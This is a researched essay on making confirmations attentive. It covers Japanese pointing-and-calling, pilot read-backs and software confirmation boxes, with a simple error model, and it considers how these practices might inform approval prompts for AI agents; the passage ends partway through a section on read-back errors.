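# Pointing-and-calling, read-back and restatement as ways to make a confirmation attentive

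## What a confirmation by restating has to do

A confirmation is a step between choosing an action and carrying it out, at which someone has to agree that the action is the right one. A person about to delete a folder may only have to click "Approve", or she may have to say what she is deleting, "the 2023 invoices", before the button will work. The second kind requires a restatement, which means she has to produce the content of what she is confirming and not just agree to it.

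Several trades rely on restatement where an error could kill someone. Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions over the radio, nurses read telephoned orders back to the doctor, and Japanese train crews practise pointing-and-calling, in which they point at a signal and say its state aloud. The same choice between clicking and restating now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Many of them stop at an approval prompt and wait for a person to allow or refuse the next action.

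Suppose the woman with the invoices meant to delete the 2022 folder but selected the 2023 one. If she only has to click to confirm, the click is the same whichever folder she has selected. If she has to name the folder, she must look at the name to say it, and she may notice the wrong year. If she doesn't, a colleague who hears her say "2023 invoices" and knows which folder is due for deletion can object.

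### Forms of confirmation, from a click to one's own words

A click, a nod or an "uh-huh" takes almost no effort and is the same whatever the person is agreeing to. Lecture slides from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies (2022) treat such a signal as a claim of understanding, which may be incorrect and which people sometimes make for other purposes. For example, someone may click "OK" on an incomprehensible message because the program won't continue otherwise.

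A pointing gesture conveys more because it picks out an object. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes a person who is asked the colour of a flower in a photograph of a flower patch. He points at one flower and asks whether it is the right one, so the questioner can see if he has picked the wrong one. Pointing does not show that he knows the flower's colour, though, and pointing at a folder does not show whether someone is about to copy it or delete it.

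Verbatim repetition reuses someone else's words, so a person can do it without understanding them. The sociologist Harvey Sacks illustrated this with an invented exchange, which Mondada (2011) discusses in *Understanding as an embodied, situated and sequential achievement in interaction*. A visitor says that he is staying in Pacific Palisades. If his listener answers "oh, Pacific Palisades", she only claims to know where that is, whereas with "oh, at the west side of town" she demonstrates that she knows. If she places it in the centre of town, the visitor can notice the misunderstanding and correct it.

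In a read-back, the receiver of a message repeats it to the sender, who can compare it with what he said. The receiver might mutter the same words to herself, so the added work is mainly in saying them to someone who knows the original. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, quote an example from recorded British conversations. One speaker gives a book's identification number as "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the other thanks him. This sequence of message, repetition and confirmation is called closed-loop communication. The "yes" matters as much as the repetition, because a sender who says it without listening can leave a wrong read-back uncorrected, which is called a hearback error.

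Restating a message in one's own words demands the most, because the confirmer has to find the words as well as say them. When the sender asks for a restatement to check whether the receiver has understood, the practice is called teach-back.

This order follows how much the confirmer must produce, which does not quite match how strongly each form proves understanding. Clark and Schaefer rank listeners' evidence of understanding "roughly from weakest to strongest" and put verbatim repetition at the top, above paraphrase, but Sacks's example points the other way. The disagreement shrinks if we separate hearing an utterance correctly from understanding what the speaker meant by it, as Clark and Brennan do. An accurate repetition is strong evidence that the listener heard the words, but not that they understood them. A paraphrase is better evidence of understanding, but it can omit a detail such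 as a digit. Someone taking down a telephone number should therefore repeat it exactly, while a patient learning when to stop a medicine should explain the instruction in their own words.

Each form also takes more effort than the simpler one before it. Clark and Brennan include formulating an utterance and producing it among the kinds of effort that communication requires, and they predict that people will use whichever available technique takes the least combined effort. If they are right, people who must restate things hundreds of times a week will gradually shift to whatever takes the least effort and still satisfies the rule.

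### Two effects, and two ways of losing them

Restating can prevent an error by making the person look or think (the attention effect). This needs no listener, so it can work for a train driver alone in a cab. Restating can also expose an error when someone or something compares the restatement with the original (the comparison effect). This can work even when the person restating isn't paying attention, provided that her words reveal the error and the comparer is alert.

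A confirmation loses its effect on attention when the response is rote, meaning that a person produces the required words or gesture from habit, without doing the check they stand for. *Just a Bit Biased* (2020), an article in the US Federal Aviation Administration's magazine *FAA Safety Briefing*, calls this the "yes, dear" response, in which people register that someone is speaking and answer automatically, without processing the request. Its aviation example is a pilot who replies "roger" to a new altitude or runway without taking in the instruction.

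Confirmation boxes in software reliably produce rote responses. MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety*, a set of course notes on interface design, explains that if a box appears after every press of "Delete", expert users come to expect it and deleting a file becomes a matter of pressing "Delete" and then "OK". UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) describes a person who closes a document after an hour of editing, sees the question whether to close without saving, and clicks "Yes" without thinking. Lecture notes from Brown University suggest a task that changes slightly each time, which would keep the habit from forming, but add that it would draw attention away. Restatement has some of this variety built in, because the right words depend on the case, but only where the cases vary. A crew whose answer to a checklist item is the same on every flight has as little need to look as the user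 pressing "OK".

Expectation bias is a different failure, in which a person looks or listens but sees or hears what she expected instead of what was there. A commuter who always takes the 8:10 from platform 4 glances at the board, "sees" platform 4, and walks past the notice of a change. SKYbrary's *Air Traffic Controller (ATC) Expectation Bias* describes the tendency as partly a product of habit and routine, and as possible in any human activity. Restating an instruction does not necessarily correct it. In the scenario that opens FAA's *Pilot Safety Tip* (2012), a pilot reports ready on runway 10, the controller clears him for takeoff on runway 17, and the pilot reads back runway 10. He is already on the runway when he sees an aircraft coming towards him. The error was audible in his read-back, but that could have helped only if someone had compared it with the clearance and spoken up in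 time.

The controller is open to expectation bias too, having just heard the pilot ask for runway 10. A pilot may also read back an instruction correctly while still thinking of the usual runway, which leaves even a careful listener nothing to correct. The FAA's *The Clearance You Expected to Hear*, a handout for private pilots, warns that a communication can appear successful while pilot and controller work from "different mental pictures".

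### Slips and mistaken judgments

Whether a restatement can expose an error depends on the kind of error. *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, a 1983 paper on computer interfaces, defines slips as cases in which the user's intention was proper but the results did not conform to it. In an example from the MIT notes, someone reaches into the refrigerator for milk, takes the orange juice and pours it over the cereal. Selecting the 2023 folder when one meant 2022 is the same kind of slip, the right action on the wrong object. Restatement suits slips well because the person has a correct intention to compare the words with, so someone who says "I am pouring orange juice on my cereal" is likely to notice the mistake.

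A mistaken judgment is an intended action, carried out correctly, that was a bad choice. Suppose the woman did mean to delete the 2023 invoices, but didn't know that the auditors would want them in March. She says "the 2023 invoices", which matches both her intention and the folder on the screen. A colleague who checks only whether she has selected the folder she named will approve the deletion. To catch the error, someone has to ask whether the invoices should be deleted at all, and needs knowledge that the restatement does not contain. The psychologist James Reason, quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, considers errors of planning much harder to detect than slips and says they can "pass unnoticed for long periods". Having to state the folder name probably won't make her question the deletion, but having to state a consequence ("the auditors will not be able to see these") might.

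Slips and mistakes are not always easy to tell apart. University of Alberta's *Human Error* presents the crash of American Airlines flight 965, which hit a mountain on the approach to Cali, Colombia, as an example of a mistake. Entering the letter R for a waypoint, a named position on the route, had selected Romeo instead of the intended Rozo. There was more to the accident than that keystroke, but the wrong waypoint by itself fits the definition of a slip. It also shows that a restatement exposes a slip only when the person takes it from the thing itself rather than from the intention. A pilot who restated the entry from memory would have said "Rozo", which was what the crew wanted, and nobody would have heard anything wrong. Only a pilot who read the name off the display would have said "Romeo".

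### A small model

Three quantities are enough to keep these effects apart. Let e be the rate at which errors arise, counted as the share of confirmations in which the action about to happen is not the one that should happen. Let s be the probability that such an error shows in the restatement. Let h be the probability that the comparer notices an error that shows. The restatement then catches a share s × h of the errors, and the rate at which errors get through is

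e × (1 − s × h).

The attention effect lowers e because a person who looks before speaking makes fewer errors in the first place. The comparison effect depends on the product of s and h, so it is zero if either is zero.

In an invented example, e = 2 per 100, s = 0.8 and h = 0.5. That value of e is plausible, since the MIT notes put the chance of a slip at any one step of a practised procedure at typically 1 to 5 percent, depending on context. In 1,000 confirmations there are 20 errors, of which 16 show in the restatement. The comparer notices 8 of these, so 12 of the 20 get through, or 1.2 per 100 confirmations. A bare click has s near zero because it looks the same whether the folder is right or wrong. With s at zero, all 20 errors get through however alert the comparer is.

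| Invented case | e per 100 | s | h | Errors getting through, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare click | 2 | 0 | any | 2.0 |
| Restatement, comparer notices half | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Restatement shows every error, comparer notices half | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Restatement, comparer notices everything that shows | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Restatement makes the person look, nobody compares | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |

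With these numbers, a better listener helps far more than more revealing wording, because h is the weaker of the two factors. The table also shows that a restatement that works entirely through comparison and one that works entirely through attention can both leave 1.2 errors per 100, so a count of final errors cannot show which effect produced the gain. Removing the listener to save time would eliminate the whole gain if it came from comparison, but none of it if it came from attention.

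The model assumes that people correct every error they notice, and it leaves out errors created by restating, as when someone who understood correctly misspeaks. Slips and mistaken judgments need separate values of s, since a mistaken judgment usually leaves no mismatch for anyone to find. The three quantities are also not independent. In an FAA training scenario, a student pilot who has flown the same departure many times expects to climb to 2,000 feet. The instruction is 3,000, but the student reads back 2,000. A controller who gives 2,000 all day could easily miss the error. The same routine would then have raised e and lowered h, and an average h across all kinds of errors would make the check look better than it is where it matters most.

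For each trade that makes its people restate, the relevant questions are how much the practice lowers e, how large s and h are in daily work, and how far repetition reduces them. The answers affect what designers could borrow for an AI agent's approval prompt. An attention effect requires only a person who still looks before speaking, whereas a comparison effect also requires a person or program that can check the restatement against the intended action.

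## Pointing and calling on Japanese railways

Pointing-and-calling is now mostly done alone, but it began with two people. According to a story The Japan Times tells with some caution, Yasoichi Hori, a steam-engine driver in the early 1900s, was losing his sight and feared that he would run past a signal. He began calling out the state of each signal to his fireman, who tended the boiler, and the fireman called back to confirm it. An observer thought this an excellent way to reduce errors, and by 1913 a railway manual prescribed it as *kanko oto*, "call and response".

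Hori's arrangement relied on the comparison effect. The fireman could also see the signal, so he could contradict Hori if Hori called a red signal green.

The pointing came later, probably in the second half of the 1920s. *Pointing and Calling*, an article on the website Nippon.com by a former train crew member, says that Japanese National Railways first made it a rule in 1970, and that operators across the country then standardised their gestures. By then the practice no longer required a partner to call back, so only the attention effect of Hori's method remained. The conductor of a Tokyo commuter train, for example, stands alone in the last car and says "ten-car stop position, OK" before opening the doors.

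### The movement and its pause

The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare teaches the practice to workplaces of all kinds, in a manual that divides it into four parts. To check that a valve is open, a worker first looks at it. With her left hand on her hip, she stretches out her right arm, points at the valve and says "valve open", still looking at it. Then she draws her right hand back to her ear and considers whether the valve really is open. Once satisfied, she swings the hand down towards the valve and says *yoshi*, roughly "good" or "OK".

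The manual calls the moment with the hand at the ear *ma*, a pause. It separates describing the valve from approving it. "Valve open" may accurately describe a valve that should be shut, and the pause gives the worker time to compare what she has said with what the job requires. The pause is easy to lose, because a worker can run "valve open, yoshi" together in one breath, which includes every required word but leaves no time for that comparison. Hurry may have a similar effect. Kajita (2017), in *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, a student thesis, found that pointing and calling still reduced errors under time pressure, but participants may have shortened the movements and paid little attention to the pointing.

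The ministry allows staff in care homes, where shouting would disturb the residents, to touch the object silently instead. The same manual also describes a group exercise in which a whole team points at a slogan, chants it and finishes with *yoshi*. This exercise is meant to build team spirit, and the manual warns that the individual check has a different purpose. Workers who learn both use nearly the same gesture for checking and for building team spirit.

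### The 1994 experiment

Japanese ministries and safety trainers rely on one experiment for their figures on pointing and calling. The Railway Technical Research Institute ran it in 1994, and Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto published it in 1996 as *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"*. Participants did a simple button-pressing task while pointing, calling, doing both or doing neither. The measure was the number of wrong presses.

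| What participants did | Wrong presses per 100 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.38 | |
| Calling only | 1.00 | 58% |
| Pointing only | 0.75 | 68% |
| Pointing and calling | 0.38 | 84% |

The last reduction is (2.38 − 0.38) ÷ 2.38 = 0.84. Put the other way, about one-sixth of the errors remained.

Pointing alone did somewhat better than calling alone, and the combination did better than either. If each removed its usual share of the errors the other left, the combined rate would be 2.38 × 0.42 × 0.32, or about 0.32 wrong presses per 100. The measured rate of 0.38 is close to that, which suggests that calling helped in a way that pointing did not. The experiment measured e, the error rate in the earlier model, so the gain did not depend on a listener.

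The 84 percent reduction may be less precise than it looks. The labour ministry's chart of the results gives neither the number of participants nor a margin of error, and 0.38 per 100 is only one wrong press in about 260. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 presses, the conditions with the highest and lowest error rates would produce about 24 and 4 errors. With two more errors in the lower condition, the reduction would be about 75 percent. That would still be a large effect, but the exact figure isn't reliable enough to plan around.

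The experiment followed a preliminary study of pointing and calling that Kiyomiya, Ikeda and Tomita published in 1965, in which people had to choose between several responses. Haga (2007), in *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement*, counts both studies as evidence that the practice prevents errors but says the reasons are not fully clear. One proposed reason is that the gesture delays a hasty response, and he says the reaction times from the 1996 paper partly support this. In his own experiment, people who pointed at shapes looked at them more reliably.

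A button task shows that the method can work for people who have just started using it at an experimenter's request, but not whether it still works for a driver who has called the same signals on the same line for fifteen years. By then the driver may say the words without looking, and the 1994 figures don't show how much of the 84 percent would remain. The task also has little in common with some of the jobs that have since adopted the practice. Takahashi and Haga, in *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果*, relay an objection from earlier researchers that workers in industrial plants point at their written instructions as well as at the equipment, a use that the existing experiments did not cover.

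Long periods of calling cause fatigue as well as habit. *メルマガ「運輸安全」* (2010), a transport safety newsletter from the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, describes a test in which about 20 people watched a screen for an hour and pressed a button when a rare target appeared among frequent dummy signals. In the second half-hour, those who pointed with a bent arm and spoke quietly made fewer errors than those who did neither, while those who stretched the arm out fully and called loudly made more. The newsletter attributes the extra errors to tiredness from checking so often. The full gesture in the labour ministry's manual may therefore suit occasional checks better than checks made every minute.

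### Evidence from workplaces

There is much less evidence from real work. Sudo and Kiyohara (2020), in *Correlation between "Pointing and Calling" method in manufacturing and degree of fatigue*, wrote that earlier studies of effectiveness had all used screens or simulated tasks, and that theirs was the first report from an actual production line. They followed 30 workers at a drug factory through ten working days of normal pointing and calling, then ten days of three times as much. Fatigue rose slightly on a 100-point scale, by 3.9 points for mental fatigue, 2.9 for the eyes and 2.4 for the arms. The workers made no errors in either period.

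That result is almost no evidence about errors, as Sudo and Kiyohara more or less concede. The site normally reports one or two accidents a year, five or six incidents and about ten near misses. Assuming 240 working days a year, that is about 0.7 events every ten days, so ten days without one would be unremarkable regardless of what the workers did. The trial also compared more calling with less, and had no period without calling. Sudo and Kiyohara advise a factory that adds a new call to consider dropping a less important one, which is modest and probably sound advice.

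Despite this, a leaflet from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare tells employers that pointing and calling reduces mistakes to about one-sixth, citing the 1994 laboratory figures. Extrapolating those figures to a building site or a railway assumes that people perform the check and keep looking when they do.

The first assumption sometimes fails completely. Hamaguchi's 2021 master's thesis, *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, describes a day of observation at a building site in Osaka. Between 9:30 and 3:00, he watched 70 tasks that required pointing and calling and never saw it done. This shows how far practice can depart from a rule, but one site on one day can't represent the construction industry, and certainly not train crews, whose employers have trained them in pointing and calling for decades.

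On the railways and in other transport, the more common worry is *keigaika*, the Japanese term for a practice turning into a formality, with rote responses in place of checks. According to the transport ministry's newsletter, operators often struggle to get staff to do the check consistently, or see it turn into a formality. The newsletter persuasively explains that pointing and calling mostly prevents simple errors, such as misreading the colour of a signal. People seldom make these errors anyway, so they rarely feel that the effort has prevented anything.

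An invented example shows how weak that feedback is. Suppose a driver checks 200 signals a day and, without calling, would misread one in 10,000. He would make an error about once every 50 working days. If calling cut his errors to one-sixth, he would make one about every 300 working days. Either way, he would make no errors on most days, so he would rarely see calling make a difference. If he stopped calling, he would probably still get through the next month without an error.

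The institute responded by developing a computer program that let operating staff try tasks with and without pointing and calling, so they could feel the difference. This is a sensible answer to the motivation problem, though believing in a method doesn't stop it from becoming automatic. The former crew member who wrote the Nippon.com article thought during his training that the gestures were just for show, and copied whatever he was told to do. Soon after he began working alone as a conductor, he skipped the call for the departure time and gave the signal to leave a minute early. The driver noticed and kept the train where it was. The writer tells the story as a lesson in why calling matters, and the call might well have made him look at the time, but the train was stopped from leaving early by a second person who knew the timetable, much as Hori's fireman knew the signals.

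### When a correct call goes out of date

In a leaflet on track workers killed by trains, the Japan Transport Safety Board counts nine fatal accidents since its founding and lists stepping onto the line without pointing left and right among the causes of past cases. A more instructive failure happened on 22 May 2015 at Hizen-Ryuo, a station on Kyushu where trains in opposite directions can pass each other. The Board's investigation report, *鉄道重大インシデント調査報告書* (2016), describes a driver who called a signal, read it correctly and still ended up on the wrong track.

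The driver was bringing an express towards the station at about 100 km/h. The signal at the station entrance showed "proceed", and he pointed and called that he would pass through on track 2. Then he heard a bang and made an emergency stop. The front of the train stopped just beyond the signal, but the dispatchers, who control trains from a central office, believed it had stopped well short of the signal. They set the signal back to "stop" and arranged for an oncoming express to wait on track 1.

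About ten minutes later, after he had inspected the line and the train, the driver received permission to restart. He thought he was already inside the station and did not check the signal again. The points in front of him now led to track 1. He felt the train swing to the left and braked, and the two expresses stopped facing each other on the same track.

His original call was correct when he made it, but the signal changed while he was walking along the track. A confirmation describes only the moment it is made, so calling the signal more attentively the first time would not have helped. He needed to check it again before restarting, or someone needed to tell him it had changed.

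A dispatcher had tried to tell him. By the dispatcher's account, he said over the radio that he was resetting the signal, and in the same message asked the driver to take a radio or mobile phone when he went to inspect the line. The driver replied only that he would take the phone and did not acknowledge the part about the signal. If the dispatcher had insisted on hearing both parts repeated, the omission would have been obvious.

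The driver of the oncoming train gives the best evidence in the report for the attention effect. As he pulled in, he was watching the platform for his stopping mark and paying little attention to the track ahead. After stopping, he pointed at the lamp that shows the doors are closed, then at the departure signal, and as he said "departure, stop" he saw the other train in front of him. Both trains had already stopped, so his check did not prevent a collision, but the routine had made him look up the line.

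### New York's striped board

Railways in China, Taiwan and Indonesia use versions of pointing and calling, but it has spread less outside Asia. The Japan Times quotes Haga as writing that it seems difficult to get foreigners to do it. The newspaper's columnist guesses that people who have never seen it feel silly doing it, and adds that Japanese companies also have to work to get staff past the embarrassment.

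New York's subway adopted pointing in 1996, after several incidents in which train doors opened in a tunnel. Before opening the doors, the conductor must point at a black-and-white striped board opposite the conductor's window. The board is at the middle of the platform, where the conductor can see it only when the whole train is at the platform. If the conductor can't see the board, the doors must stay shut.

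The fixed board makes this a better check than a gesture alone. A conductor can say "stop position, OK" from habit wherever the train has stopped. But if a New York train overruns, the board won't be opposite the conductor's window, and a supervisor on the platform could see the conductor pointing at a bare wall. In the earlier model, the board raises s, the chance that an error shows, but only for errors in stopping position. A conductor can point correctly at the board without noticing a passenger caught in a door.

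Toronto's subway introduced a similar check after guards opened doors on the wrong side of the train. The guard points at a green triangle on the platform wall. The city's streetcar operators stop at a track switch and point at it before continuing, to make sure it is set for their route.

GO Transit, the regional rail service around Toronto, followed in March 2021 with a version closer to the Japanese one. Before opening the doors, a crew member points towards each end of the train and announces that the platform is clear, then does the same after closing them. Because the platform is clear at nearly every stop, a crew member who points and says "clear" from habit will usually be right and will look much like one who is checking. GO Transit's version therefore depends more heavily on the crew member actually looking. The Nippon.com article reports "noticeable success in reducing errors"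 in New York, but gives no figures to show how much the board contributed.

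## Laboratory tests of why pointing and speaking help

The 1994 button experiment can't show where the benefit comes from, because the pointing, the speaking and the time they take could each have reduced the wrong presses. If the benefit comes from looking, a crew member who says "clear" without looking doesn't get it.

In 2007, Haga sorted the existing explanations into four kinds. Pointing may direct attention to the object. Using the eyes, ears, mouth and muscles together may make the check more reliable. Speaking and moving may raise arousal, which keeps the worker alert. Making a gesture between seeing and acting may hold back a hasty response. Only this last explanation had any experimental support at the time.

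Knowing why pointing and speaking help is useful to anyone who wants to shorten the practice or move it to a new setting. A button that stayed locked for two seconds would work as well if the benefit came entirely from the delay. If the benefit comes from where people look, the lock would help only if they spent those two seconds looking at the right thing.

### Where the eyes go

To test the claim about attention, Haga fitted 20 students with an eye tracker and showed them a row of seven square frames on a screen. A triangle or a square appeared for three-quarters of a second in one of the six frames on either side of the centre. A second shape then appeared in the centre frame, and the student clicked a mouse if the two matched. Ten students pointed at every shape, ten kept still, and none were allowed to speak. In the last of the 60 trials, the first shape was a triangle with a notch at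 its tip, and the experimenter asked afterwards whether the student had noticed the notch.

| | Pointing | Keeping still |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze reached the first shape | 95.7% of trials | 75.2% of trials |
| Average time the gaze stayed there | 0.45 s | 0.37 s |
| Correct answers in the matching task | 97% | 98% |
| Students who noticed the notch | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The students who did not point failed to look directly at about a quarter of the shapes, but they answered as accurately as those who pointed, because it is easy to tell a triangle from a square out of the corner of the eye. Haga had deliberately chosen an easy task and did not expect a difference in errors, but he did expect the students who pointed to notice the notch more often.

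He also measured how many frames short the gaze fell when it missed the shape. The average was 1.25 without pointing and 0.72 with it. Each miss is at least one frame, so the average could be below one only if he counted students who never missed as zero. The measure therefore partly repeats the first row of the table.

The notch shows that people can look at something for longer without scrutinizing it. Pointing directs their eyes to a place, but the task still largely determines what they take in there. The students had to know whether the shape was a triangle, and the notch had no bearing on that. Similarly, a person who has to name a folder before deleting it may look straight at its name, read it correctly and miss a note beside it saying that forty colleagues use the folder.

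An experiment this small could easily have missed a real gain in noticing, though. Two of the ten students who kept still saw the notch, so the difference would have been significant at the usual 5 percent level only if at least eight of the ten pointers had seen it. Even if pointing tripled the chance of noticing, from 20 to 60 percent, an experiment with ten people per group and one notch each would detect the effect only about one time in four. The gaze figures are more reliable because each student contributed 60 trials.

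In other experiments, pointing also steered attention. In *The effect of "Finger-pointing and Call" on orientation of visual attention*, Shinohara, Morimoto and Kubota (2009) had people point and call at a cue showing where a target was about to appear. This helped them detect the target, and the pointing mattered more than the calling.

Mitobe and Higuchi (2016), in *Does finger pointing toward drug names prevent confusion between similar names*, used a task closer to real work, since Japanese healthcare workers customarily point at drugs and prescriptions. Sixteen people looked at four drug names and decided as quickly and accurately as they could whether a target name was among them. When they pointed, they looked at each name longer and more often, but they made fewer errors only when the display contained exactly one name similar to the target. Mitobe and Higuchi suggest that pointing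 reduces errors only where errors are fairly common. That is plausible, but a gain in one condition with 16 participants needs to be replicated before a hospital relies on it.

Looking longer at one thing leaves less time to look at others. Miyazawa, Nakahira and Okamoto (2016), in *Measurement of eye-moving and error-preventing effect in case of finger-pointing and call*, planned an experiment on this with car drivers about to pull away. They predicted that people who pointed at a mirror would react more slowly to something appearing elsewhere, or miss it altogether. They note that a train driver checks a few signals with time to spare and rarely meets unexpected traffic, whereas a motorist has to watch several pedestrians and cars at once. There are no results yet, but the prediction follows fairly directly from Haga's finding that the gaze stays longer where the finger points.

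### Speaking and memory

The idea that using several senses makes a check more reliable is hard to test by itself, because each added sense comes with an added action that also takes time. The idea no longer appears in the list of five functions that Miyazawa and colleagues drew from earlier research. That list instead includes two narrower claims, that calling strengthens memory and that it helps people tell signals that need a response from those that don't. Shigemori, Sato and colleagues (2013), in *Human error prevention effect of point and call check*, report confirming five functions, including the effect on memory, in five experiments. Several of these researchers worked at the Railway Technical Research Institute, which also produces training in the method, so an independent replication would be useful.

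Takahashi and Haga tested memory for the kind of written instruction that plant workers point at. They showed 16 students an instruction such as "1A motor, 1954 rpm" for four seconds. The students either pointed at it and read it aloud or kept their hands on their thighs and read it silently. After a distracting task lasting 1 or 30 seconds, they had to pick the right device from 16 that differed only in their model numbers, then type in its setting.

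The students made fewer errors overall when they pointed and read aloud, but only because they recalled the setting more accurately. They picked the wrong device, which is a slip, about as often either way. The method might still prevent such slips if workers pointed at the device itself just before operating it, which the students did not do. Some students' comments also suggested that pointing and reading aloud had interfered with memorising.

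Outside Japan, psychologists have studied the speaking half of the practice as the production effect, in which people remember words they have read aloud better than words they have read silently. Lu, Wang and MacLeod (2025), in *Production increases both true and false recognition*, describe the advantage as small when one group reads everything aloud and another reads everything silently, and considerably larger when the same person reads some words aloud and others silently. A common explanation is that the spoken words stand out from the silent ones. Icht, Mama and Algom (2014), in *The production effect in memory*, argue that the silent words can be remembered better instead if they are few enough to be the unusual ones.

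The comparison between separate groups is more relevant to a crew that must call out every item. *Production improves recognition and reduces intrusions in between-subject designs* (2023), an updated meta-analysis, confirms that speaking reliably improves recognition in such comparisons but finds no gain in overall recall. Fawcett and Ozubko (2016), in *Familiarity, but not Recollection, Supports the Between-Subject Production Effect in Recognition Memory*, add that in these comparisons speaking makes words more familiar but does not help people recollect encountering them. If this carries over to work, a crew that calls out three critical items should remember those items better than a crew that calls out thirty.

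What people say matters too. Saying "yes" aloud to every word on a list does not help people remember the words. A worker who only says "OK" at each valve would probably remember the valves no better than one who says nothing, whereas "valve three open" at least includes the valve's number and state.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Takahashi and Haga, whose students improved in recall but not in recognition. However, the tests were quite different. The meta-analysis did find a gain in recall for words near the end of a list, and remembering a single setting for at most 30 seconds, as the students did, is a similar task. The students' recognition test was also unusually hard, with 15 near-copies of the right answer. Even so, the gain in recall may not be robust, because Kajita found in her student thesis that pointing and calling under time pressure did not improve memory.

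Reading aloud can also produce false memories. In their five experiments, Lu and colleagues gave people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "awake" and "tired", which all suggest a missing word, in this case "sleep". Reading a list aloud improved recognition of its words, but also made people more likely to say they had seen the missing one. Someone who has called out valves one, two and four might similarly become more certain of having checked valve three. This is a guess based on word-list experiments, and the meta-analysis found that people who read aloud produced fewer words that weren't on the list in free recall. Still, the possibility is a reason not to accept "I remember saying it" as proof of a check.

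Reading a text aloud helped people remember it but not understand it in four experiments that used passages from reading-comprehension tests (Roberts, Hu and colleagues, 2023, *Reading text aloud benefits memory but not comprehension*). Speaking the facts aloud is therefore unlikely to do much against a mistaken judgment. Memory also matters most when time passes between the instruction and the action, so it matters less when a person confirms something on a screen and acts on it a second later.

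### Arousal

The evidence that pointing and calling keeps people alert is thin. In an experiment published on the website of IEEE EMBS, a biomedical engineering society, researchers compared several ways of confirming something while measuring oxygen-carrying haemoglobin in the brain. The level rose most when people pointed and called. Flight Safety Australia's *Point it, call it, get it right* quotes a human-factors specialist at Australia's aviation regulator who similarly argues that the brain is more active when a person points and speaks.

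Moving an arm and talking should increase brain activity whatever the person is attending to. To show that the activity helps, researchers need to measure errors over a long, dull task. The hour-long screen test that the Japanese transport ministry described comes closer to that. If arousal caused the gain from the small gesture and quiet voice, the effort of the full version seems to have cancelled out that gain.

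### Delay and changing rules

*The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes* (Shinohara, Naito and colleagues, 2013) describes a second experiment from the 1996 paper by Haga and colleagues, in which pointing and calling reduced responses set off by an improper signal. These are the hasty errors one would expect a pause to prevent. Shinohara and colleagues point out that the method suits someone checking that the windows are locked before leaving home, but would be useless or harmful in a sport that demands instant reactions, where a pause is a disadvantage.

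Their own experiment suggests that the method does more than slow people down. Twenty people aged 20 to 39 saw two digits and made a decision about them using one of three rules. A cue just before the digits indicated which rule to use. In one session the rule could change between trials, and in another it stayed the same. The researchers compared how people performed with and without pointing at the cue and calling it out.

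When the rule could change, people responded faster after pointing and calling. They were no more accurate, but only 199 of the 7,992 recorded responses (about 2.5 percent) were wrong, which left little room for improvement. They did not rate the task as more demanding. The gesture came before the digits appeared, so it couldn't delay the response to them. But it did affect the time people spent preparing, and a faster response after the cue does not mean the whole job took less time.

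Shinohara and colleagues explain the result through inner speech. In other experiments on switching between tasks, people did worse if they had to keep repeating an irrelevant word, which suggests that they normally use words to bring the next rule to mind. Saying the rule aloud would do this more reliably. The researchers also draw on a model in which familiar signals trigger habitual responses unless a supervising process intervenes. They suggest that speaking allows that process to intervene even in a familiar situation, and so may prevent slips.

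This is a reasonable account of how restating could interrupt a habit, but the experiment doesn't quite test it. The gain was in speed, with no change in errors, and it appeared when the rule kept changing. The job of a driver who passes the same signals every day is more like the session with one rule. If the result holds outside the laboratory, calling should help most at an unusual signal or after a change of route.

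### Repetition and time pressure

Like the 1994 experiment, these studies were too short for pointing and calling to become an old habit. Shinohara's participants each gave about 400 responses, the number a driver who checks 200 signals a day would give in two days. Takahashi and Haga's students finished in about an hour.

People can speak without paying attention to what they are saying. A parent can read a bedtime story aloud, with suitable expression, while thinking about work. Students who read a Sherlock Holmes story aloud have reported more mind-wandering than students who read it silently, and listeners could barely tell from the voice when a reader's mind had wandered. A supervisor who hears the right words in a normal tone therefore has little evidence that the speaker was paying attention.

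The second experiment in Kajita's student thesis shows how people might drop part of a check under time pressure. She divided pointing and calling into three actions: pointing, speaking, and turning the face squarely towards the characters to read them. People got faster with practice, with or without a time limit. They kept doing all three actions when there was no limit, but with a limit they no longer always turned to face the characters in the later part of the task, though they kept pointing and speaking to the end. Kajita suggests that they found turning a nuisance, or left it out on purpose to save time.

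If that pattern is general, it makes the practice harder to supervise, because the finger and the voice are the parts a supervisor can easily observe. But the evidence comes from a student's laboratory study, and a person can read something without turning their whole face to it. Errors still fell under time pressure in Kajita's first experiment, although she notes that part of the task was searching for items, which pointing may have made easier.

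Evidence from one workplace weakly suggests that the benefit can outlast the novelty. According to Flight Safety Australia, New York's transit authority said that incidents of wrongly positioned trains fell by 57 percent within two years of conductors starting to point. The figure is hard to interpret because a conductor points only after the train has stopped, which can't change where it stops. The fall makes more sense if the authority was counting doors opened in the wrong place, or if drivers stopped more carefully once they knew that someone would check. In the second case, the gain would have come from the driver's attention, not the conductor's.

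## How often pilots read clearances back wrongly, and why

When a pilot reads back a clearance, the controller hears it, whereas most pointing and calling is now done without a second person. Control facilities record their radio traffic, so researchers can count errors in ordinary work instead of relying on laboratory tasks.

### One exchange, and why "roger" is not enough

*Excess Words, Partial Readbacks Score High in Analysis of Pilot-ATC Communication Errors* (Koenig, 1997) reproduces a timed exchange between an approach controller and the pilot of a flight with the invented name Universal 744. The controller tells the pilot to turn left to a heading of 340 degrees. Five seconds later the pilot repeats the call sign, the direction of the turn and the heading. The controller does not reply. He next speaks 26 seconds later, to tell the pilot to descend to 2,000 feet.

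That silence confirms the read-back. If the pilot had said "three one zero", the controller should have repeated the heading or the whole instruction. Treating silence as a "yes" saves time on a crowded frequency, but the pilot can't tell whether the controller compared the two headings or had turned to another aircraft.

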